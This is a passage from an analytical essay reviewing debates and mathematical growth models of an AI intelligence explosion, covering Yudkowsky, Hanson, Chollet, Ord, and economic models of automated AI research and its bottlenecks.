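Applying this history to machines requires a link between what is hard for evolution and what is hard for engineers. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should generally find things easier because they can plan ahead. Evolution almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, for example, because a partly formed wheel is no use to an animal. But even if engineers found every stage easier than evolution did, the last stage could still take them the longest. They might need eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach ours. Yudkowsky would be "astonished" by this, because human and chimpanzee brains share most of their structure. His argument assumes that engineers would build something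 like a brain, and he notes that machines already play chess by quite different means.

The fifth step also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If intelligence rises linearly with the total effort put into improving it, growth is only exponential, as with constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation. Doublings get closer together only if the curve of intelligence against effort bends upward. Yudkowsky thinks the hominid record is either straight or bends slightly upward, but admits that stronger selection could explain the bend. The record is therefore good evidence against sharply diminishing returns between apes and people, but much weaker evidence for acceleration.

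It contains no direct evidence about levels above the human one. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for the curve to become much less favorable to designers just at that point, and that human minds are clearly far from optimal. For example, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

### Was the human advantage a one-off?

Language may explain much of why people went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not. It let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated across millions of brains and many centuries. A species can gain this ability only once. If it explains most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, bigger brains and better algorithms may have contributed little, and we could not expect an AI to make a similar leap beyond people.

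Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously but replies that people may be only slightly past the threshold, since they still have to put their thoughts into words and teach every child from scratch. Machines that could transfer whole skills to one another would be much further past it. However, the first crude ability to share knowledge may have brought most of the benefit, and Yudkowsky admits that growth records can't easily settle the matter. His stronger point is that some other thresholds plainly lie ahead, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code.

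### What a digital mind could do

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed such abilities in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey that explicitly does not assume Moore's law will continue. The main ones are speed, copying, editing and shared goals.

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is physically possible for a mind to run a million times faster than a brain, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds. Experiments would still take time, and astronomers and particle physicists already schedule every minute on their instruments, so faster thinking would mostly leave them waiting. But many laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that in those fields the researchers limit progress more than the equipment does.

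Because software can be copied, one trained AI system can become a large workforce. Suppose a company trains an AI researcher on 100,000 chips, and each copy needs ten chips to work at human speed. When training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies. The copies can work all 168 hours of the week, while people work about 40, so they put in as many hours as 42,000 people. If one copy spends a week learning a new technique, the company can replace the others with duplicates of it, whereas 10,000 people would each need a week to learn it.

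Those hours would not necessarily produce 42,000 people's worth of discoveries. *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay on AI research, argues that putting more computing power and AI agents to work on a problem will bring more loss and repetition. Human groups have this problem too. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a 62-move online game against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Yudkowsky used the game to show how poorly human brains combine, since the team could not copy its best player's skill to everyone else. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, and accepted that this weakened the example substantially.

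Programmers, or the AI itself, can also change one part of a system, test the new version against the old one and keep whichever works better, which people can't do with their own brains. Copies of an AI can start out with the same goals, which could let them avoid the rivalry and secrecy of human research, though their goals may diverge once they begin to edit themselves. None of these advantages depends on further improvements in chips.

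### Emulated and enhanced people

The first intelligent machines might be emulations of human brains, and the same advantages would apply to them. At first, an emulated researcher is one more researcher. Feedback begins only when emulations improve whatever limits their own number, speed or ability.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains the difference between a one-time gain and a compounding one with a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. His income rises once, but it would keep growing if he reinvested the payments. Similarly, chip engineers who use faster computers get a small benefit. Yudkowsky guessed that machines from ten years in the future would bring their next generation of chips forward by only a month or so. But if the engineers were emulations running on the chips they designed, chips that were 64 times faster would make them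 64 times faster too.

Yudkowsky based this example on Moore's law to keep the mathematics simple, but called the law itself "a red herring". A halt in chip progress would delay the emulations less than it would delay us. At 64 times human speed, they would do ten years of work on the next breakthrough in 57 days, if their factories and instruments had sped up as well. That is a large assumption, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected that the model left out what even the simplest growth models include. Emulations could also improve without better chips, by finding ways to run on less computing power or by editing themselves to think better.

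Enhanced human intelligence would feed back on itself once enhanced people developed the next enhancement. If the method were genetic, each generation would have to grow up before it could do so. A hundredfold gain requires 49 successive improvements of 10 per cent, which would take more than 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. Drugs or brain implants could work sooner, but they would have to improve a brain whose size and basic design were already fixed. More likely, enhanced people would build AI sooner, which would be a single boost.

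### Hanson's case against a lone winner

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky predicted "FOOM", a fast, local jump in capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and by "local" he meant that one AI would far surpass everything else.

The posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begin with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy. Hanson thought that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s, it had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded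 that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson made a similar point about the great jumps in past growth, which he identified as the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a smaller lead than some earlier innovations had, mainly because others could copy them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that innovation mostly consists of "lots of little things", with an occasional bigger one. If AI advances this way, a single system working alone is unlikely to outpace everyone else combined.

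Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions, like the bond, had done little to make his team better at inventing. On copying, he argued that hominids kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements could not cross between species. Improvements to one AI might not transfer either, if other systems had a different design or the AI's makers kept the improvements secret. He also distrusted arguments from past growth, because everyone picks a different precedent. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online critic chose prophecies of a new world, none of which have come true.

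Hanson's account of innovation has more evidence behind it. Yudkowsky expects a lone winner mostly because he expects enormous returns on reinvestment, and the two disagreed about how large those returns would be. He also conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing ideas, and that this had made Hanson's scenario more plausible to him. But AI progress can accelerate without a single winner. Hanson was arguing against a *local* explosion, and still expected fast progress. In the future he modelled, emulated workers can be copied like any other software, and the world economy doubles in between a month and a year, compared with about fifteen years now.

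### Possible bottlenecks

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) goes through a list of limiting factors that Sandberg had suggested. It assumes that people have already built a human-level AI that understands its own design, and counts a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level as an explosion.

| Possible limit | Reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Companies and rival governments would fund a working human-level AI even in a weak economy. |
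| Slow experiments | More and better researchers would find faster ways to experiment. |
| Complex software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
| Scarce hardware | This would slow only the early stages, because falling costs would allow more copies. |
| Limited bandwidth | Much of the research splits into parts that need little communication. |
| The speed of light | Electronic signals are so much faster than nerve signals that there is room for a thousandfold speed-up first. |

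The replies on software and hardware would fail if chips stopped getting faster or cheaper. They were also optimistic about speed. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the speed at which chips carry out sequential steps had hardly risen since 2004. The reply about light avoids this problem because it depends only on how slow neurons are.

Loosemore observes that companies complain about a shortage of skilled researchers, not about how slowly experiments run. It would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of both at once. This is a fair reason to think more researchers would help at first, but it doesn't show how far progress could go before experiments became the main constraint. According to the article, nobody knows where that limit lies.

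### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence is not something inside a brain that a designer can simply increase, and that every intelligence is specialised for its own situation. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, the thing that improves itself is civilisation, and a cleverer brain is just one more part of it. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

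Chollet appealed to a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods can learn more of them than others. A rule that learns from past tosses works for any biased coin, whereas one that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance suits only a coin with that bias. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating. General intelligence can therefore be a matter of degree. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) similarly argues that an intelligence explosion requires only the ordinary, fuzzy concept of intelligence.

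Yudkowsky's main example about culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This shows that a machine can sometimes rebuild a cultural tradition quickly. But Go has exact rules and every game ends with a clear result. Much of science has neither, so the example applies best to work that a computer can check easily, such as some programming. A machine also doesn't have to rebuild human knowledge from scratch, since it can read what people have written.

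The argument from high IQs is weaker. Human brains are all similar in size and design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about a mind with a hundred times the capacity. As Yudkowsky points out, the same reasoning applied to the cleverest chimpanzees would have ruled out human achievements.

Chollet has since made a different argument for a ceiling. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him comparing increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where eventually "any improvement is marginal". The comparison would count against a large explosion if people were already close to the limit, but it is not evidence that they are.

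Chollet's claim that people's brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design is also hard to believe. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. Even with a bottleneck that severe, the speed-up would be very large.

Chollet says that science has advanced at a steady pace for decades, even though it should be speeding itself up. In its reply, MIRI broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracy, which a single AI would not have. This part of the reply is less convincing, because another obvious explanation is that problems have become harder about as fast as the number of scientists has grown. Yudkowsky considers this explanation in his 2013 paper and accepts that, if it is right, AIs spreading onto more hardware would not do much better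 than human scientists working in parallel.

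## The mathematics of a self-improvement loop

Most mathematical models of self-improvement build on a single equation:

Rate of change of A = k × Aᵖ

A measures how good the AI systems are, for example by their algorithmic efficiency. The constant k sets the pace, and the *growth exponent* p describes how strongly the rate of progress depends on A. If doubling A doubles the rate, p is 1; if it quadruples the rate, p is 2; and if it leaves the rate unchanged, p is 0. The three versions of Bostrom's equation correspond to exponents of 1, 2 and 0. In economic models, p depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

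To solve the equation, let A start at 1. When p is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, as e^(kt). For any other p, the solution satisfies

A^(1 − p) = 1 + (1 − p) × kt

When p is below 1, A grows as a power of time. For example, p = ½ gives A = (1 + kt/2)², which keeps getting steeper but eventually falls behind every growing exponential. When p is above 1, the left-hand side is a negative power of A, which approaches zero only as A goes to infinity. The right-hand side falls to zero at t = 1/((p − 1)k), so A goes to infinity as t approaches that time, which is the finite-time singularity.

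In the table, A always starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year if the rate held steady.

| Growth exponent p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold growth after | Millionfold growth after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 88 years | 2,900 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.2 years | 10.8 years | 14.4 years |
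| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 2.79 years | 2.88 years | 2.89 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 1.44 years | 1.44 years | 1.44 years |

With an exponent above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. However small that percentage is, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) measures time in units in which an ordinary exponential would grow by a factor of about 2.7. An exponent of 1.1 then gives a singularity after 10 units, 1.01 after 100 and 1.001 after 1,000. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, and at exactly 1 there is none.

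Real progress would not follow the equation exactly, but the argument doesn't require it to. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that if A always grows at least as fast as k × Aᵖ, for some p above 1, A becomes infinite no later than the date in the formula. If p is 1 or less and k stays below some fixed limit, A never becomes infinite.

### How much of Moore's law the loop needs

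Solomonoff's 1985 model has two equations. In the first, the research community grows each year in proportion to the computing power its budget buys. In the second, the percentage growth in computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Together they imply that a large community grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size.

The date of the singularity depends only weakly on the budget. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human research community, the equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money they take about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

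Ord restates the model in terms of speed, using Yudkowsky's series in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Both versions assume Moore's law, in that a fixed amount of research always produces another doubling. Solomonoff identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the critical part of the equations.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with the same assumption, that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. But Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic because, although some advances do multiply each other's effects, such as a sorting method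 that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the output per circuit, much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect.

He therefore tried weaker assumptions, in which the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow only in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power is then proportional to knowledge squared. If people did the research at a steady pace, each doubling of computer power would take longer than the one before, so Moore's law would not hold. But once computers do the research, the singularity returns. It disappears only if total computing power is merely proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth.

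In the squared case, each doubling of computing power takes 41 per cent more research than the last. In the proportional case it takes twice as much, which exactly cancels the benefit of having twice the computing power to do it. So in models of this kind, a singularity still occurs as long as the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. In the chip industry, each doubling has taken about 14 per cent more effort than the last, which is well below that limit, although chips weren't doing the industry's research. With this change, the argument's premise is a parameter, the rate at which doublings get harder, rather than a trend.

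### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Economists choose a power of A largely for convenience, and Ord asks what happens under other rules. Suppose the rate of change of A is some function f(A). A small gain then takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A), so the total time to go from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. There is a singularity if this total is finite and f(A) is positive all the way up, but not if the total is infinite.

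For powers of A, the total time is finite whenever p is above 1, so growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Other functions can produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. If f(A) is A × log(A), the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If that logarithm doubles every year, A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This double-exponential growth eventually outpaces every exponential, and successive doublings of A take roughly 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of the time of the first. But if the series continues, those fractions add up to infinity, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

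This kind of growth occupies a narrow range. Moravec found that raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the singularity, while multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm gives triple-exponential growth and still no singularity. Ord thinks A × log(A) could describe a real process if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as the community grows, in proportion to log(A). Any duplication of work or increase in the difficulty of ideas could easily push the process out of this range. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this equation to a power law because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

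Jafari and colleagues use the same integral as a safety test. If an operator limits power or computing so that the integral stays infinite, a singularity is impossible. Capability could still grow as fast as A × log(A), so the test is a weak guarantee on its own. The paper also describes controls that hold capability below a chosen level.

### The length of the loop

All these equations assume that feedback is instantaneous. But an AI system has to design its successor and the successor has to be trained before the successor can contribute, so improvement comes in steps that may last months. The volume of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker thirty metres apart also rises in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap.

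A self-improvement loop with steps of fixed length cannot produce a singularity, however large the finite gain at each step. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A², it reaches infinity at time 1. If A instead increases by A² once per time step, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but every value is finite because there are only finitely many steps before any given date.

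Ord therefore lets the length of the steps change, and proves a theorem with two conditions. A singularity occurs if and only if

1. the generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many trips around the loop fit into a finite period, and
2. the gains have an infinite sum, so that A passes every level.

The two conditions are independent, and enormous gains can't make up for loop times that shrink too slowly. Ord gives one example without a singularity and one with. In the first, the loops take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, and each one multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four loops, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the loop times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity.

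In the second example the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. The generation times now add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains still add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite at that point. Yet one year before the singularity, the process has completed about 10²⁰⁰ loops and A has risen by only about 461. Anyone living through the two processes would find the first far more explosive. The theorem classifies processes by what happens at the very end, so it is of little use for judging how much happens in the first few years.

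It does show that a physical process could go to infinity only if its generation time fell towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but that software is a tiny part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

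If the generation time has a floor, the later course of the explosion depends on how much each loop improves A. Suppose that every loop improves A by 10 per cent and that AI researchers shorten the loop from a year to a week, but no further. Growth speeds up from 10 per cent a year to about 142-fold a year, then stays exponential at that rate until A nears some ceiling. If the percentage gain keeps rising from loop to loop, growth remains faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

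Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of such a delay in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. For illustration, they borrow estimates from a working paper by Chan and colleagues that imply a growth exponent of 1.39, with A initially growing fast enough to double every 4.5 months. Without any delay, A reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If each improvement takes three months to reach the AI workforce, there is no singularity, but most people would still call the growth an explosion, since the logarithm of A, and therefore its number of digits, doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run.

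### What measurements can reveal

Jafari and colleagues suggest testing for a runaway process by estimating the exponent from logged data. The exponent is the percentage rise in the rate of progress for each 1 per cent rise in capability. But Ord points out that whether A reaches infinity depends on the whole course of f(A). An exponent of 1.4 over the range observed so far could later drop below 1, and an exponent of 0.9 could rise above 1. Even growth rates that increase every month needn't lead to a singularity. If the monthly rate goes from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

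A measured exponent above 1 is still evidence that progress is accelerating now, which for most purposes matters more than the behaviour at infinity. Li and colleagues consider how soon an ideal observer could detect the acceleration. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the starting pace and how strong the acceleration would be. In their illustration, if each improvement is 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 of them to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5 per cent chance of error. That takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine, which take about 17 months and leave less than two months. Real observers have noisier data and don't know the starting values.

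Chance and uncertainty about the exponent p also widen the range of possible dates. If each improvement is a doubling, random variation alone gives the singularity in this model a 90 per cent range of roughly 10 to 32 months. If someone is sure that p is above 1 but thinks it could be arbitrarily close to 1, their average expected wait is infinite, because the values closest to 1 put the date so far off. The median wait in the same illustration is still only about 17 months.

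### When infinity depends on the measure

Whether growth looks explosive or steady can depend on the scale used to measure it. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten accepts that an exponential version of the Elo chess rating scale would predict results as well as the original. He still considers Elo the natural measure, because chess officials chose it before any debate about AI and divide players into classes of equal width on it.

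Ord shows that the choice between measuring a quantity and measuring its logarithm matters less than it seems for the question of a singularity. When a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Switching between the two can make faster-than-exponential growth look ordinary, but it can't create or remove a finite-time singularity.

The choice of measure does matter when one measure has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures. If an AI system becomes perfectly reliable at some task on a certain date, this measure goes to infinity, while the system's success rate reaches 100 per cent. The infinity doesn't mean that anything impossible has happened. Ord compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, where an early description of space and time contained an infinity that turned out to come from the choice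 of coordinates.

Chess gives a similar example. Felten reports research suggesting that perfect play would have an Elo rating of about 3,600, which caps both versions of the scale. A program that never made mistakes would have an infinite number of moves between errors, but its rating would still be finite. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he adds that the practical benefit of falling error rates can also be limited. In his simple model, an AI system adds nothing until it makes fewer mistakes than people, most of the benefit comes soon afterwards, and further reductions in errors add little.

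This affects how to read popular measures of AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates them by *time horizon*, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Algorithmic efficiency has a milder version of this problem, because even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work whose results are hard to check. A singularity in efficiency would therefore not guarantee a machine that surpasses people at everything.

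### Is such growth physically possible?

Felten's first post in the series, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, raised a more basic objection. He wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, and that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity. He also noted that faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity, a distinction Ord later worked out in detail. Felten's next post treated such growth as "ruled out", a stronger conclusion than the first post had supported.

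The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human history is a counterexample. The world's population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. The 1960 curve that Thorstad mentions reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date. But the counterexample doesn't depend on the trend continuing. It shows that a real quantity can grow faster than exponentially for a long time, and that this growth can stop well short of the equation's singularity.

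Proponents claim only that the equation holds over part of the range, so a ceiling refutes them only if it is low. With an exponent of 1.5 and the starting rate used in the table, the equation reaches thousandfold growth in 2.79 years and infinity in 2.89. If it failed just after the thousandfold mark, it would have been right until about five weeks before the predicted infinity.

The equations don't determine where the ceiling lies. Jafari and colleagues derive limits from a data centre's power supply, cooling, memory and bandwidth, and show that such fixed limits can rule out a singularity. Ord lists several limits that would apply before any absolute limit on intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best neural network may be far worse than the best algorithm, and the available training data may leave out much of what a system needs to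 learn.

Princeton CITP's second post makes an argument that doesn't rely on ceilings. It starts from chess, where, as Thorstad also notes, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in ratings. If designing AI is similar, the rate of progress might be proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Intelligence would then grow over time T roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten finds this "very plausible" based on his work in complexity theory, but concedes that "we can't know for sure". The chess evidence depends on treating Elo as the right scale, and a rating doesn't measure how much research a program could do. Still, his equation is as consistent as Solomonoff's, and choosing between them requires a model of how AI labour turns into better AI.

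## Growth models of automated AI research

Economists have a standard model of how research labour turns into better technology. Charles Jones devised it to repair a fault in the growth theory of the early 1990s, which predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction did not fit the record of industrialised economies. The number of researchers had grown exponentially during the twentieth century, while economic growth had stayed roughly constant. Jones's equation for the production of ideas explains how both can be true:

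Rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each of them is.

Lambda (λ) measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at once. If λ were 1, ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. At 0.6, progress is only about four times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

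Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which economists call "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(−β) when the workforce is fixed. A tenfold rise in A therefore cuts the growth rate by 60 per cent if β is 0.4, and by 82 per cent if β is 0.75.

A fixed workforce therefore can't sustain even exponential growth, because the growth exponent p is then 1 − β, which is below 1. The growth rate stays steady only if the workforce expands fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the long run, A grows r times as fast as the workforce, where r is λ/β. If r is 1.5 and the workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, A grows by about 6 per cent. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. When research effort grows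 at a steady rate, r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, so it measures the returns to research effort.

### When AI systems do the research

In Jones's economy, better technology does not by itself produce more researchers. In automated AI research it does. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A stand for their algorithmic efficiency, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) do in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* If the chips that run these systems supply an amount C of computing power, the research workforce is C × A. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. Ord puts this workforce into Jones's equation:

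Rate of change of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δC^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With the chips fixed, δC^λ is a constant. This is the equation for a self-improvement loop again, with k equal to δC^λ and a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of A now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger, which happens when λ > β (equivalently, r > 1).

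The table shows two cases that differ only in how hard it is to find new ideas. In both, λ is 0.6 and A initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Effect of a tenfold gain in A on its growth rate | 58% higher | 29% lower |
| Thousandfold growth after | 3.4 years | 11 years |
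| Millionfold growth after | 4.3 years | 42 years |
| Infinite after | about 4.5 years | never |

If A kept tripling every year, thousandfold growth would take 6.3 years. The left-hand column therefore shows an intelligence explosion that starts gradually. A grows about 3.5-fold in the first year, which would be hard to distinguish from tripling, and about twelvefold in the third.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. Heavy duplication of work weakens the feedback even when the returns look favourable. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, r is 1.5, p is 1.33 and the equation diverges after 2.7 years. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but p is only 1.1 and the equation diverges after 9.1 years.

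Progress can also be very fast even as it slows. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which AI software is doubling in efficiency every month when research becomes fully automated. The example ignores duplication for simplicity. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

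The monthly doubling in this example comes from the size of the new workforce. Forethought expects that a company that can train a leading AI system will soon be able to run millions of copies on the same chips. How many researchers those copies equal depends on how much computing each one needs. If a system has to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. In Jones's equation, a workforce 100 times larger makes progress about 16 times faster when λ is 0.6. This one-time increase raises k but doesn't change p, so it can make an explosion happen sooner but doesn't turn a slowing process into an accelerating one.

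Growth would be exponential if r were exactly 1, but that seems too precise a value to arise by chance. Forethought suggests that politics could keep growth close to exponential anyway. Governments might tighten controls whenever AI seemed to be advancing too fast and relax them whenever it seemed to stall, much as they did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What the model needs from history

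Moore's law plays no part in this derivation. Chips enter only through the constant C, so p would not change if computing power stopped getting cheaper. A growing stock of chips would add to the acceleration, but the model doesn't depend on that growth or on AI progress having accelerated in the past. With the same λ and β, a steadily growing number of human researchers could produce ordinary exponential progress, and the loop would still run away once AI systems replaced them.

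The model still relies on past data to estimate λ and β, and those estimates can reflect the effects of hardware growth. Past researchers worked with ever larger computers, and each increase in scale may have made new easy improvements available. Forethought accepts that with a fixed stock of chips, ideas might get harder to find more steeply than the historical record suggests.

The result also depends on the difficulty of research following a power of A with a constant exponent. Forethought argues that if researchers find the easiest ideas first and each idea improves efficiency by some percentage, then a fixed number of doublings in efficiency for each doubling of effort is a natural result. It also cites evidence from manufacturing, where the cost of solar panels and transistors fell by a roughly constant percentage for each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. The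 comparison is loose, because making more panels isn't the same as doing more research. Forethought calls most of its support speculative or indirect, and says that a mistake here could overturn its analysis. At best the exponents hold over a limited range, since r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that any program could do on the available chips.

The problem of choosing a scale in Chalmers's argument doesn't arise here, because A has a practical meaning, the number of researchers that a given chip can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that the level of technology has no natural unit, so data can't determine β alone but can determine a ratio such as r.

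### More labour, not more intelligence

Making A measurable means that the equation no longer describes intelligence. The number of AI researchers in the model grows, but each stays exactly as able as the first. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend time making themselves smarter, and would presumably choose whatever mixture of the two worked best.

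That inference is reasonable if the first systems can do everything that AI research requires. If they can't, the model overestimates their contribution, because Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable units, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which few people who have supervised students would believe. The paper also compares efficiency gains to population growth, and a larger population doesn't help with a task that none of its members can do. The period when AI can't yet do some research tasks requires a separate calculation.

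A company that learns to train models with less computing power can often make either the same model for less money or a better one for the same money. Forethought gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of the first and GPT-4 as an example of the second, and notes that developers are usually more excited by the second. To include gains in ability in r, Forethought counts a more capable model as a "doubling" of software if it raises the total output of AI labour as much as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the mathematics intact but makes r much harder to measure. Someone has to judge how many copies of the old model one copy of the new model is worth, and there may be no such number for problems the old model could never solve.

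### Can research be divided without limit?

A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by building a second, identical factory. Doubling the inputs to research may not double the knowledge produced, because two teams might write the same paper. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by the head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from this difference. It argues that extra researchers help only as far as someone can split the work into useful pieces, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

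λ doesn't cover this, because it only makes extra researchers less productive, and enough of them can still drive progress to any speed. If λ is 0.6 and technology is tripling every year, the equation implies that a workforce 34 million times larger would double it every ten minutes. Trammell considers a robot factory whose engineers are trying to make production more efficient. However many engineers join the project, the factory's productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and with today's tools some of those steps have to wait for others.

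To fix this, Trammell adds a quantity to the model that he calls *parallelization technology*. It covers anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many factory layouts side by side, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Its level at any moment limits how many researchers a field can use, so effective research effort is the smaller of that limit and the number of researchers available. Trammell thinks that in the past the number of researchers was usually the smaller of the two, but automation could reverse that.

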